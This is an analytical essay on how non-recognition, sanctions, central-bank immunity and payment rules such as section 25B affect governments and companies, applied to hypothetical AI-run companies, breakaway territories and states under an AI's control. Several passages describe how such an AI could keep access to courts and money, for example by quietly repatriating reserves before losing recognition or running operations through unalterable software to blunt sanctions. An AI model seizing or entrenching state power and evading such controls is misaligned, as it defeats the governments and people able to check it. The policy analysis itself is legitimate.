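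National Petrochemical still lost, because it had tried to get the chemicals out of the United States despite President Carter's ban on exports to Iran during the hostage crisis. The trial judge dismissed the case again in 1989, this time for illegality. According to the *1990-91 Survey of International Law in the Second Circuit*, the appeals court in 1991 treated even an otherwise lawful shipping contract as unenforceable when it was part of an illegal scheme.

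In *Liberia v. Bickford* (1992), Liberia's interim government sued its former American lawyers for about $1.7 million that they held for a state mining company. The lawyers said nobody had settled who represented Liberia, then in a civil war. Charles Taylor's rival administration asked to join the case. The State Department supported the interim government's standing and did not mention Taylor's. The judge followed the department, allowing the interim government to sue and refusing the Taylor administration's request to join.

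Field objects that these letters let diplomats decide who may use the courts, a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. The judge in the Liberian case could have relied instead on the fact that Washington still accepted Liberia's ambassador. Field's objection has force, but the practice is useful to the State Department, which can refuse to recognize an AI-controlled government and still let it bring one claim, then decline to support the next. The court in the Iranian case suggested that it might object if the executive arbitrarily allowed some suits and blocked others, but did not say what it would do.

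Companies owned by an unrecognized government have a better chance of being allowed to sue than the government itself. The *Restatement (Third)*, the leading American summary of foreign relations law, says the bar on suing does not extend to them. A trial judge may not follow this, as the first dismissal of the Iranian company's suit shows. The safest structure is a company incorporated in the country where it sues. The Soviet government wholly owned the trading company Amtorg, but Amtorg was incorporated in New York, and in 1934 a federal court let it sue as a citizen of that state.

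Private citizens of a recognized state can sue in US courts even if the United States does not recognize their government. A federal judge allowed an Iranian carpet exporter to do so in 1987. A trader from an unrecognized breakaway territory would have more difficulty in federal court, because the statute that lets foreigners bring ordinary claims there refers to citizens of "a foreign state". The trader could try a US state court instead.

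### Suing in England

English law on this point developed from *Luther v. Sagor*, a dispute over timber. The Soviet authorities seized a company's timber in Russia and sold it to a buyer who brought it to England, where the company sued to get it back. The trial judge ruled for the company because Britain had not recognized the Soviet government, so he could not treat its confiscation decree as law. Britain recognized that government de facto while the appeal was pending, and in 1921 the Court of Appeal held that the buyer owned the timber. *Recognition in Australian Private International Law* (Underhill and Pender) explains that recognition is retroactive, so courts treat the government's earlier acts as though it had been recognized when it performed them.

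*The Unrecognized Government in American Courts* (Borchard, 1932) recounts a similar American case about standing to sue. In 1929, an appeals court revived the Chinese Nationalist government's claim on an insurance policy because Washington had recognized that government after the trial.

English judges have sometimes avoided the harsher results of non-recognition by attributing an unrecognized state's acts to a recognized one. In *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. Rayner & Keeler (No 2)* (1966), the Zeiss optical foundation in East Germany sued in London over the use of its name. Its opponents argued that its lawyers had no authority to act because their instructions depended on a local council set up under the law of East Germany, which Britain did not recognize. The House of Lords treated East Germany as a subordinate body that the Soviet Union had created to govern on its behalf. Britain recognized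 the Soviet Union's authority there, so the House of Lords gave legal effect to the council's acts.

The Court of Appeal used the same reasoning in *GUR Corporation v. Trust Bank of Africa* (1986). The dispute concerned a contract to build a hospital and two schools in Ciskei, one of the "homelands" that apartheid South Africa had declared independent. Britain did not recognize Ciskei, and the trial judge held that it could neither sue nor be sued. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that South Africa was still entitled to govern the territory and had delegated power to Ciskei's government. Underhill and Pender cite the objection that South Africa had meant to make Ciskei independent, not to delegate power to it.

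When the judge asked whether letting Ciskei sue would conflict with British policy, the Foreign Office replied that the court had to work this out for itself. A British minister who wants to let an unrecognized authority bring one useful claim therefore cannot simply tell the court that the authority should have access, as an American official can.

English judges use the factual test described earlier for governments, as opposed to states, unless ministers have stated a position. The test comes from *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey* (1992), a case about a cargo of rice that Somalia had bought. The ship's captain refused to enter Mogadishu because of the fighting, a judge ordered the rice sold, and the court held the proceeds. A conference in Djibouti had named an interim government, and its prime minister, who was living in a hotel in Riyadh, hired English lawyers to claim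 the money.

Mr Justice Hobhouse held that the interim government failed on all three main factors, because the conference had not followed Somalia's constitution, the government did not control the country, and the Foreign Office had not dealt with it as a government. He added that a constitutional government may keep its status for a time after losing control, while an insurgent government must establish control before it gains that status. Field prefers this approach to the American one, because the judge uses the Foreign Office's information without letting it decide the case.

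The Somalia test would not help a breakaway territory, because a certificate that the territory is not a state would end the inquiry. Its governing body could sue in England only if a judge found that it held its powers from a recognized state, as in the Ciskei case. It would then be suing as a subordinate part of the country it claimed to have left.

Not every court follows the English approach. After a coup in Fiji, the new government sued in New Zealand to stop a landlord from taking back its diplomatic premises. The landlord argued that Fiji no longer had a government. The judge inferred recognition from a ministry letter describing normal dealings between the two countries. The UK Supreme Court has since rejected that kind of inference.

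For companies, Parliament has provided a substitute for recognition. The Foreign Corporations Act 1991 applies when someone questions whether a company from an unrecognized territory legally exists. If a "settled court system" applies the territory's laws there, British courts must decide that question, and related ones such as who may act for the company, as if Britain recognized the territory as a state. The Act does not explicitly require human judges. A territory whose courts relied heavily on an AI could use the Act if it persuaded a British judge that those courts were settled.

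Australia had passed a similar law in 1989 because of uncertainty about Taiwanese companies. According to Underhill and Pender, this uncertainty was part of the reason a steel company owned by Taiwan's government had abandoned a multibillion-dollar mill in Australia. Congress had already addressed the problem for American courts in the Taiwan Relations Act. Like that Act, the British and Australian laws last until the legislature repeals them, so they are more secure than a letter from the State Department.

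### Expropriations and everyday acts

Courts are most cautious about expropriations. In *Sabbatino*, the US Supreme Court declined to question Cuba's seizure of the sugar. It applied the "act of state" doctrine, under which courts do not judge what a foreign government does on its own territory. The Court limited its ruling to governments that the United States recognizes at the time of the suit. Congress then narrowed the protection by telling courts to decide many claims over seizures that violate international law.

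If an unrecognized AI-run government nationalized a mine, anyone who bought the ore would therefore risk owning something that might not be legally theirs in countries that did not recognize the government. Buyers would probably demand a discount or ship only to countries that did recognize it, unless they expected later recognition to validate the purchase, as it did in *Luther v. Sagor*.

Courts more readily give effect to ordinary private acts. After the Civil War, American courts upheld many transactions made under Confederate law. In *Baldy v. Hunter* (1898), the Supreme Court accepted that a guardian in Georgia had lawfully invested a child's money in Confederate bonds. In a 1924 case about Soviet decrees, Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote that a court could treat an unrecognized government as no government at all. But Borchard notes that Cardozo allowed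 exceptions "under pressure of some insistent claim of policy or justice".

In *Carl Zeiss*, Lord Wilberforce suggested a similar exception for private rights and routine administration. Lord Donaldson supported the idea in the Ciskei case, saying that it was one thing to treat a government as outside the law but "quite another to treat the inhabitants of its territory as 'outlaws'". In a 1977 case about hotels in northern Cyprus, Lord Denning would have gone further and given effect to the everyday laws of any authority in effective control, but the other two judges did not join him.

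The International Court of Justice gave the best-known version of the exception in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa was occupying the territory after the United Nations had ended its right to govern there, and the court said other states must not recognize its presence as lawful. The court considered South Africa's official acts for Namibia invalid, except for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those would only harm the people who lived there.

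The exception protects inhabitants, so it should not matter whether a clerk or an AI kept the register. It also applies where recognition would be unlawful, which makes it hard to remove by diplomatic means. But an advisory opinion does not bind national courts, which have applied the exception unevenly. In *Adams v. Adams* (1970), an English court refused to recognize a divorce because the judge who granted it owed his appointment to Rhodesia's rebel government. Parliament later had to pass legislation to validate such divorces. In *Emin v. Yeldag* (2001), another English judge accepted a divorce from northern Cyprus.

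Courts have been less willing to accept trade documents from unrecognized authorities. In *Anastasiou* (1994), the European Court of Justice held that Britain could not accept export certificates from the northern Cypriot authorities for citrus fruit and potatoes. Importing countries that rely on such certificates need to be able to check them with the officials who issued them, which they could not do with an authority they did not recognize. Other countries might therefore accept an AI-run territory's marriage certificates but reject its safety certificates for exported goods.

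### An unpaid invoice

Suppose an AI administers a breakaway territory with its own courts and sells $4 million of computing time to a foreign buyer, who uses it but does not pay. The United States and Britain do not recognize the territory, but they have not banned trade with it. Who can sue depends on who signed the contract as seller.

| Seller | Who sues | If the buyer is in New York | If the buyer is in London |
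|---|---|---|---|
| The governing authority | The authority, in its own name | Barred, unless the executive supports the suit | Barred, unless a recognized state stands behind the authority |
| Its company, registered in the territory | The company | Possible, but the buyer can contest it | Allowed, if the territory's court system is settled |
| Its company, registered in Delaware or Singapore | The company | Allowed | Allowed |

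If the authority was the seller, it could transfer its right to payment to someone who can sue. In *Upright v. Mercury Business Machines* (1961), a New York company had not paid for typewriters it bought from an East German state enterprise. An American who had acquired the right to payment sued for the price. The appeals court held that the United States' nonrecognition of East Germany was not, by itself, a defense for the buyer. The authority could also avoid the problem by charging in advance.

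A company registered in the territory should choose New York or English law in its contracts, so that judges have less need to consult the territory's laws. It would still have to prove that it existed and that the person who hired its lawyers had authority to do so, the point disputed in *Carl Zeiss*. In New York, a government license for the sale, like the one in *Ronair*, could strengthen its case.

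The company registered abroad has the simplest claim if it made the contract itself. If it only owns shares in the seller, the debt is owed to the seller. The company also depends on the country that registered it, which could dissolve it or freeze its property.

Any seller that sues also accepts the court's rules. *Guaranty Trust* notes that even a foreign sovereign must obey these rules, including the duty to disclose evidence, when it brings a claim. If the buyer argued that the computing service had been faulty, the seller might have to hand over records of how the AI had run it. Some AI-run sellers might prefer to write off the $4 million rather than disclose those records.

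The result would be different if the US or British government had made the sale illegal. An American court agreed to hear National Petrochemical's claim, but the company still lost because of an export ban. A ban on buying computing services from the territory could defeat the claim in the same way, even if a Delaware company had sold them.

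## Control of state assets held abroad

States keep gold, currency reserves, companies and buildings in other countries. People often confuse three questions about this property: who owns it, who may give instructions for it, and whether another government has blocked it. When a government blocks, or freezes, an asset, the owner keeps title but may not transfer it.

Recognition mainly settles the second question. A change of government does not change who owns the assets, because the state or its central bank keeps title, and a government can block the assets of a state it fully recognizes. But when two people claim to speak for a central bank, whoever holds its gold has to know whose instructions to follow, and a court will usually start from its own government's position on recognition. Three recent disputes had different combinations of answers.

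| Asset | Owner | Who may give instructions | Has a government blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela's gold in London | Venezuela's central bank | In dispute since 2019 | Not by a British sanctions order |
| Afghanistan's reserves in New York | Afghanistan's central bank | The US government accepts two Afghan economists for half, and nobody for the rest | Yes, by the United States in 2022 |
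| Russia's reserves in Europe and elsewhere | Russia's central bank | Russia's central bank | Yes, by the EU, the United States, Britain and others in 2022 |

### Rival boards and Venezuela's gold

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. That is roughly half of the country's gold reserves, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Deutsche Bank AG, London Branch (respondent) v Central Bank of Venezuela* (2023). Neither side in the litigation disputes that the central bank owns the gold.

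The dispute arose because two boards claimed to run Venezuela's central bank. Nicolás Maduro appointed a president of the bank in June 2018. In July 2019 Juan Guaidó, whom Britain by then recognized as interim president, appointed an "ad hoc" board to represent the bank abroad. He acted under a "Transition Statute" passed by the opposition-controlled National Assembly, elected in 2015. A week later the country's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, declared the appointment void.

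Both boards sent instructions to London. Deutsche Bank, which owed the central bank about $120 million on a gold swap, asked a court in May 2019 to appoint receivers to hold the money. A year later the Maduro Board sued the Bank of England for breach of contract and asked for a fast hearing because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Bank responded with a stakeholder application, in which someone who holds property but makes no claim to it asks a court whose instructions to follow. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Maduro Board v Guaido Board judgment* (2022) records that Deutsche Bank and the Bank of England were neutral between the boards.

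The first judge ruled for the Guaidó Board in July 2020. Three months later the Court of Appeal disagreed. It thought Britain might recognize Guaidó as the person entitled to be president while accepting that Maduro exercised the powers of the office, and it wanted the Foreign Office to clarify. The Maduro Board supported this view by citing a 1937 case about the Bank of Ethiopia for the rule that de facto recognition prevails over de jure recognition.

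In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected that approach, holding that the Foreign Secretary's statement recognizing Guaidó was conclusive and left no room for implied recognition of Maduro. The ruling settled who was president, but not whether Guaidó's appointments to the board were valid under Venezuelan law.

The court applied the act of state doctrine to Guaidó's appointments. Because Britain recognized him as head of state, the appointments counted as acts of the Venezuelan executive, which English judges would not question. The exception for acts outside a state's territory did not apply because he had made the appointments in Caracas, even though the gold was in London. The exception for cases where validity is only a side issue did not apply either, because the Maduro Board was challenging the appointments directly.

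The doctrine does not protect the rulings of foreign courts, so the Maduro Board had one argument left. If English courts recognized the Venezuelan tribunal's judgments, those judgments could undo the appointments. The Supreme Court sent that question back to the Commercial Court, but warned that English courts could not give effect to a judgment whose reasoning depended on Guaidó not being president, because that would contradict the British government.

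This reasoning did not depend on who ran Venezuela. The Guaidó Board accepted that Maduro's government had at least a degree of effective control there but argued that this was irrelevant. Guaidó could therefore appoint a board that English courts would treat as valid even though he controlled no ministry in Caracas, and the board that ran the central bank's offices could not withdraw the bank's gold.

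### When Britain recognizes neither side

Mrs Justice Cockerill took up the remaining question in the High Court's *Deutsche Bank -v- Central Bank of Venezuela* (2022). She refused to recognize the Venezuelan judgments, partly because they assumed that Guaidó was not president. She also found that the tribunal had breached natural justice, or basic procedural fairness. Guaidó's side still did not get the gold. Fountain Court's *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022) covers two further rulings that autumn.

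Guaidó's interim government disbanded before the appeal was heard, and from 5 January 2023 Britain recognized neither him nor Maduro. The Maduro Board argued that the one-voice principle therefore no longer applied, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in June 2023. Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency* explains that the judges read the government's letter as changing its position only for the future, so they still had to respect the appointments Guaidó made while Britain recognized him. Macfarlanes' *Court of Appeal upholds application of one voice principle* (2023) interprets the ruling the same way. The case went back to the Commercial Court, which would decide what should happen next.

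This position is the closest precedent for an existing state under an AI's control (kind C) with no recognized rival. Britain had stopped backing anyone, but the people running the country still did not get the gold back. For more than three years, nobody could give the Bank of England an instruction it would act on. The effect was much like a freeze, although the gold was held because authority over it was unresolved, not because of a British sanctions order.

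An AI-run government might have a better chance of controlling state assets held at the Bank of England if nobody had appointed a rival board. The Bank would then have only one set of instructions, and if ministers took no position on recognition, the factual test described earlier could favor the AI.

### The claims of 2026

The UK government's *PM statement on Venezuela* (2026), issued the day US forces captured Maduro in January, said Britain had regarded him as an illegitimate president. After his removal, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper told Parliament that the gold would remain frozen, according to Fox News' *World leaders criticize US capture of Nicolas Maduro*.

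The Supreme Court had valued the gold at about $1.95 billion. Its value had since risen to roughly $4 billion in October 2026 (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*), then fallen to about $3.6 billion by late November (Ruiz, 2026, *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold*). Thirty-one tonnes is almost exactly a million troy ounces, so each $100 change in the price per ounce changes the total by about $100 million.

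Acting president Delcy Rodríguez's government demanded the gold abroad and also negotiated for it at home. Jorquera (2026) reported in *AN 2015 y el régimen acuerdan renovar todo el TSJ* that in August its delegates and representatives of the 2015 National Assembly agreed to free the gold. The Assembly's consent mattered because Guaidó's board drew its authority from the Assembly's statute, and Britain had continued to recognize that Assembly after the disputed 2020 elections.

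In September the *Financial Times* reported that the two sides were close to a deal to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. According to The Express Tribune's *Venezuela nears deal to move $4b gold reserve to New York* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold but could not sell it immediately. The government could use the gold as collateral for loans, including loans to rebuild after two earthquakes in June. Such a deal would end the argument over authority, but it would also allow an American president to block access to the gold.

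Rodríguez formally demanded the gold's return in October and called the Bank's conduct "robbery", according to Perfil's *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* (2026). *Venezuela Orders Action to Win Back Gold* (Martinez, 2026) reports that her government also told its foreign ministry and attorney general to press the claim. The British Foreign Office maintained that it was not a party to the case and that the courts and the Bank were independent.

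Chris Elmore, the British minister for the Americas, then visited Caracas in December. He was the first British minister to go there in 16 years, and the two countries had announced in September that they would exchange ambassadors again, according to CR Hoy's *Venezuela y Reino Unido dialogan en Caracas sobre el oro retenido* (2026). The Venezuelan delegations told him they now accepted the central bank's board in Caracas as the only legitimate authority over the gold. They had formally notified the British court of this, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición pactan que el Banco Central de Venezuela disponga* (2026).

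The Venezuelan state radio headline *Venezuela y Reino Unido respaldan al BCV por oro en Londres* (Bastidas, 2026) presents Britain as a party to the agreement, but the article describes an agreement only between the two Venezuelan delegations. Elmore's public remarks did not mention the gold.

The case is still open. La Verdad's *Enviado británico visita Caracas en medio de presión por el desbloqueo* (2026) reports that the Bank of England says it cannot act until the parties obtain a new British court order establishing who has legal authority over the gold. The agreement should make that order much easier to get, because the two sides no longer contradict each other. A judge may still want proof that the Assembly's delegates could bind the ad hoc board, since Europa Press describes them as representing only one sector of the opposition. If the judge is satisfied, the gold could be released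 without Britain recognizing anyone.

If a rival blocked an AI-run government's access to reserves in London, that government could likewise offer the rival a share of the money, or a say in how to spend it, in return for a joint statement to the court. Foreign ministers who relied on the rival to keep the reserves from the AI would have little control over that bargain.

### Companies and buildings

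Recognition can also decide who runs a state's companies abroad. Venezuela's state oil company owned Citgo, a large American refiner. After the United States recognized Guaidó in 2019, he appointed new directors, and Maduro's side challenged them in Delaware. The court accepted the US President's recognition of Guaidó as binding and applied the act of state doctrine, much as the British judges did later. Guaidó's appointees therefore kept control.

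Controlling Citgo did not protect it from Venezuela's creditors. In November 2025 a federal judge in Delaware approved a sale of shares in Citgo's parent company to pay them. A rival government that gains state assets abroad through recognition may spend most of its time defending them.

In 1967, Taiwan's government, which Japan then recognized as the government of China, sued to remove some of the students living in a dormitory in Kyoto. Japan switched its recognition to Beijing in 1972, while the case was pending. In 2007, Japan's Supreme Court held that Taiwan's government had lost its authority to represent China in the lawsuit when Japan switched recognition.

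### Immunity for central banks

Central-bank reserves have stronger protection from creditors than most state property. Under the FSIA, creditors cannot seize property that a foreign central bank holds "for its own account" unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived that protection. In 2011 the federal appeals court in New York applied this rule to about $105 million that Argentina's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The creditors argued that the central bank was an arm of the Argentine government, but the court held that the funds would be immune even if that were true.

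Britain's State Immunity Act treats a central bank's property as non-commercial, so a creditor generally needs the bank's written consent to seize it. In *AIG Capital Partners v. Kazakhstan* (2005), a judge in London applied this protection even to securities that a commercial custodian held for Kazakhstan's central bank.

Central banks can waive state immunity, as Venezuela's did for money that Deutsche Bank had handed to receivers. Stephenson Harwood's *Central Bank of Venezuela waives state immunity* (2023) explains that in July 2023 a judge held that immunity did not apply and let the receivers make payments from the money to Deutsche Bank. One creditor could therefore collect while the rival boards were still disputing control of the central bank.

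Legislatures can also override a recognized state's control of its assets abroad. In 2012 the US Congress passed a law directing that about $1.75 billion in bonds linked to Iran's central bank go to victims of terrorism who held judgments against Iran. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), and the United States recognized Iran as a state throughout.

Central-bank immunity belongs to the state, so it normally survives when other countries refuse to recognize the state's government. As a result, creditors of an AI-run government (kind C) might be unable to seize its reserves even while the government itself was unable to spend them. A breakaway territory (kind B) that Britain did not recognize as a state could not count on British immunity for its central bank.

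### Afghanistan's reserves

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion in its largest account, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Taliban controlled the bank's building, staff and records, but the United States did not recognize them as Afghanistan's government and would not let them draw on the account.

Relatives of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 also tried to collect from the reserves, as did other victims with judgments against the Taliban. The relatives had won a default judgment for billions of dollars against the Taliban and others in the Havlish case.

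In February 2022 President Biden blocked the reserves. He set aside $3.5 billion to benefit the Afghan people and left the other $3.5 billion in New York while the courts considered the victims' claims. That September the first half went to a new Swiss foundation, the Fund for the Afghan People, which keeps its money at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Two Afghan economists sit on its board with an American and a Swiss official. The State Department certified the economists' authority over the money, using the Federal Reserve's procedure for foreign accounts.

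The United States thus found people to give instructions on behalf of Afghanistan's central bank without recognizing any government in Kabul. The arrangement protected the money, and by mid-2025 the fund had earned several hundred million dollars in interest, but it had not paid for any project in Afghanistan.

In *Havlish v. Taliban*, the victims relied on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which lets people with certain terrorism judgments collect from the blocked assets of a "terrorist party", including those of its agencies or instrumentalities. They argued that Afghanistan's central bank became an instrumentality of the Taliban when the Taliban took it over.

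The trial judge, George Daniels, rejected this in February 2023 for two reasons. The reserves had immunity because they belonged to the central bank of a foreign state. Treating the bank as the Taliban's would also have required him to find, in effect, that the Taliban were Afghanistan's government, which only the President may decide.

In August 2025 a majority of the federal appeals court in New York also ruled against the victims. It held that the reserves were immune because they were the property of Afghanistan's central bank, so the Taliban's creditors could not take them even though the Taliban had taken over the bank. The court refused in March 2026 to rehear the case, and the victims petitioned the Supreme Court.

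The dissent argued that the majority had conflated recognition with immunity. This objection has some merit. Whether the Taliban control the bank is a question of fact that a judge could answer without accepting them as Afghanistan's lawful government, and the FSIA does not mention recognition. But if control were enough, an armed group could expose a country's savings to the group's creditors by seizing the central bank, and the people it had conquered would lose the money.

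The same problem could arise if an AI's developer owed large damages and the AI later came to run a state. Under the majority's reasoning, the developer's creditors could not take the state's reserves just because the AI directed the central bank. The 2002 law would help them only if the debtor was a terrorist party.

Recognition by one country also does little for assets in another. Russia recognized the Taliban government in July 2025, but that gave the Taliban no right to the reserves in New York.

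### Russia's reserves

A recognized government can still lose the use of its reserves abroad. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain and several allies prohibited transactions with Russia's central bank, which immobilized about $300 billion, close to half of its reserves. Most of the money is in the EU, largely at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

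None of these countries withdrew recognition from the Russian state or Vladimir Putin's government. Nobody appointed a rival board for Russia's central bank or disputed who ran it. Euroclear knew who was giving it instructions, but the law prohibited it from following them.

The EU initially had to renew the measures every six months by unanimous vote, so any one member could have blocked renewal and ended them. In December 2025 it removed that risk with an open-ended ban on returning the reserves, but it did not confiscate them. Later that month EU leaders could not agree to lend the immobilized money to Ukraine, partly because Belgium feared that Russia would hold it liable, and they chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Meanwhile, Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about 18 trillion roubles.

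Western governments have been more willing to use the income from Russia's frozen reserves than to confiscate the reserves themselves. Since 2024 the EU has directed most of Euroclear's extraordinary profits from the reserves to Ukraine, and the G7 countries have used such profits to support about $50 billion in loans. Supporters of full confiscation say Russia's violation of international law justifies it as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make a wrongdoer stop or pay. Opponents say countermeasures should be reversible and confiscation would breach the immunity that also protects every other country's reserves.

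Sanctions are a more direct way to keep an AI-controlled entity from money abroad than withdrawing recognition. A sanctions order works whether or not the entity has a rival, and it can cover companies and individuals as well as governments. The order specifies what it prohibits, and the authority that issued it can license exceptions. Withdrawing recognition leaves the result to judges and banks, and can give the money to someone else.

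However, sanctions need a legal basis and a target that the law can describe. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, partly by listing the addresses of its software. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Treasury could not block the parts of the software that nobody could alter or control, because they were not anyone's property. An AI that ran some of its operations through such software could make the same argument, although the Treasury could still sanction the people and companies that dealt with it.

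### Which AI-controlled entities have such assets to lose

An AI-run company (kind A) may have money and computers in many countries, but it owns them as private property. Company law determines who may decide how they are used, so withholding recognition would not affect the company's control of them. To stop the company from using them, a government would need sanctions, a court order or a prosecution.

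A breakaway territory would begin with few or no assets abroad. It might claim part of the reserves of the country it had left, but it would probably need that country's agreement. Yugoslavia's five successor states did not sign an agreement dividing the federation's foreign assets until 2001, about a decade after it broke up.

Any reserves the territory later built up abroad would be under the control of whoever held them. Before the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, the three countries had deposited gold at the Bank of England. Britain never recognized the annexation de jure, but in the late 1960s it sold the gold and used the proceeds to compensate British people with claims against the Soviet Union. It replaced the gold in 1992, after the three countries regained their independence. The United States instead froze its Baltic deposits in 1940, continued to recognize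 the countries' prewar diplomats, and let them pay for their missions out of the frozen money.

An existing state under an AI's control has by far the most foreign assets to lose. It could have reserves in London and New York, embassies, and shares in foreign companies, all acquired before the AI had any influence. Foreign governments could cut it off from these assets by recognizing a rival government or imposing sanctions.

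Foreign governments would have to act before the assets moved. Until a foreign government withdraws recognition or blocks the account, the central bank's instructions are normally valid, even if an AI drafted them. Hugo Chávez's government brought about 160 tonnes of Venezuela's gold home in 2011 and 2012, years before the dispute over the gold that stayed abroad. An AI that expected to lose recognition could have its central bank do the same, and the transfer would look like ordinary reserve management.

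## Central-bank accounts and payment systems

A government that controls its money still depends on banks to move it. Suppose a country's health ministry owes an American company $2 million for medicine. The ministry's bank cannot use American settlement systems directly, so it sends an instruction, usually over the Swift messaging network, to a correspondent bank in New York, which holds dollars for it and makes and receives payments on its behalf. The correspondent deducts $2 million from that bank's account and sends it to the company's bank through a settlement system such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire. If the country's central bank has an official account at the Federal Reserve, it can pay from that account without a correspondent.

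Cards and stablecoins are other ways to make payments. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary currency, usually at one dollar per token.

| Layer | Who admits users | Main test | Does recognition matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official account | The central bank that holds it | Whether the applicant does a central bank's work | Yes, above all when control of the account is in doubt |
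| Domestic settlement system | Usually the local central bank | Eligibility under local law, and risk | Rarely, because foreign banks can go through a local one |
| Correspondent bank | The bank itself | Identity checks, money-laundering risk and sanctions | Only indirectly |
| Swift | Swift, a cooperative of banks | A license and supervision, or governmental status | Not formally |
| Cards | Card networks and their member banks | Identity checks and sanctions | Not formally |
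| Stablecoins | Issuers and exchanges | Identity checks on their own customers, and sanctions | No |

### Official accounts

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) has kept accounts for foreign authorities since 1917. More than 200 institutions held over 550 accounts there in early 2023, according to the New York Fed's *Central Bank & International Account Services*. They use the accounts to make payments, store gold and securities, and invest spare dollars. Gulf Times' *How the Fed serves US foreign intelligence* gives an older figure of $3.3 trillion for the accounts' total holdings, about half of the world's official dollar reserves. It also reports that US officials have used the accounts to track money movements, so Washington can monitor the reserves a government keeps there.

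A Reserve Bank may open accounts for foreign banks and foreign states if the Federal Reserve Board consents. For this purpose, the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines a foreign state to include "any foreign government", without mentioning recognition. The New York Fed's policy is narrower, and an undated internal manual generally limits accounts to institutions with central-banking responsibilities, such as issuing currency, licensing banks and managing reserves. The applicant sends its founding laws, the New York Fed's lawyers review them, and the Board decides. If the country or its officials cause concern, senior managers take over the review, which may include consulting the State Department or the Treasury.

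The central bank of a breakaway territory (kind B) could do all of this work with an AI in charge. It would still need the Board's approval, which an objection from the State Department would probably block. The territory could instead try to keep its reserves at another country's central bank, the Bank for International Settlements in Basel or a large commercial bank. Each would decide for itself, but few would want a dispute with the US government over a small customer.

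### Section 25B, step by step

If the New York Fed paid out a foreign state's money on the wrong person's orders, the rightful owner could demand it again. Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act (12 USC 632) can remove that risk. Congress added the relevant paragraphs in April 1941, when Germany occupied several European countries whose governments had fled abroad. They work as a chain:

1. A Reserve Bank holds property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognizes, or of that state's central bank.
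2. A representative whom the Secretary of State accepts as accredited to the United States certifies to the Secretary who has authority over the property.
3. The Secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the Reserve Bank.
4. The Reserve Bank follows the person's orders. The law conclusively presumes that these payments are lawful, and the bank owes nothing further to anyone for them.

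The same protection covers insured commercial banks. The United States used it on 25 January 2019, two days after recognizing Juan Guaidó, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified that Guaidó could control certain Venezuelan government and central-bank property at the New York Fed and insured banks (Galbraith 2019, *United States Recognizes the Opposition Government in Venezuela and Imposes Sanctions*).

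Lack of recognition stops different entities at different steps. A breakaway territory fails at the first step because the United States does not recognize it as a state. An existing state whose government has lost recognition passes the first step but has no accredited representative to take the second. If Washington recognizes a rival government, that government's ambassador can name someone else, who then gains control of the account.

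The break does not in itself make a payment illegal. The New York Fed could still follow an uncertified order, but it would bear the risk of having paid the wrong person. It ordinarily follows orders without a certificate because nobody disputes who runs the account. Its manual describes getting a certificate when ownership or management of an account is uncertain. An existing state under an AI's control (kind C) would therefore need no certificate until something prompted the U.S. government to ask who ran the account.

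Section 25B defines the "person" who gives the orders as an individual, or a corporation, partnership, association or similar organization. An AI system is none of these, so the Secretary could not name one directly, but could name a company that an AI ran or an official who did whatever the AI advised.

Recognition does not automatically bring section 25B certification. Months after Washington recognized Delcy Rodríguez, 14 members of the House of Representatives were still urging the administration, in a letter of 14 July, to issue that certification to the current authorities of Venezuela's central bank (Office of Rep. Chuy García, 2026).

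If sanctions block the property, the Secretary can act under section 25B only after learning that the necessary license has been or will be issued. The license may restore normal service, allow the owner to make a single transfer out, or direct the money to one recipient. In 2020, Guaidó needed a Treasury license to pay Venezuelan health workers from blocked funds, even though he already had his certificate.

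### Correspondent banks and settlement systems

Most foreign banks do not need an account at the Federal Reserve. Even an American institution can settle through another institution's account there, according to the Federal Reserve's *Master Account and Services Database*. An AI-run company (kind A) would simply be a bank's customer.

Under guidelines the Federal Reserve adopted in 2022, that company would have to be legally eligible and have a clear, enforceable legal basis for its operations to become a payment firm with direct access. The Federal Reserve has since explored a limited "Payment Account" for firms that mainly make payments. In the meantime, its Board has encouraged Reserve Banks to pause requests from the institutions that receive the strictest review. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large banks, supports the pause.

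Correspondent banks matter more for everyday trade. They have to check who their customers are, watch for money laundering and obey sanctions, and they can close an account when the risk outweighs the fees. No general rule forbids them from serving a bank in an unrecognized territory. But a correspondent relies partly on the foreign bank's own supervisor, and a supervisor in an unrecognized territory will find it harder to join international bodies or sign agreements to share information. Nonrecognition can therefore make a bank look riskier, even though correspondents don't test for recognition itself.

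Government approval does not always overcome this caution. In 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the authorities there froze about $25 million connected to North Korea. As part of nuclear talks in 2007, the United States agreed to the return of the money to North Korea, but commercial banks would not handle the transfer. The New York Fed eventually sent the money to Russia's central bank, which passed it to a Russian commercial bank.

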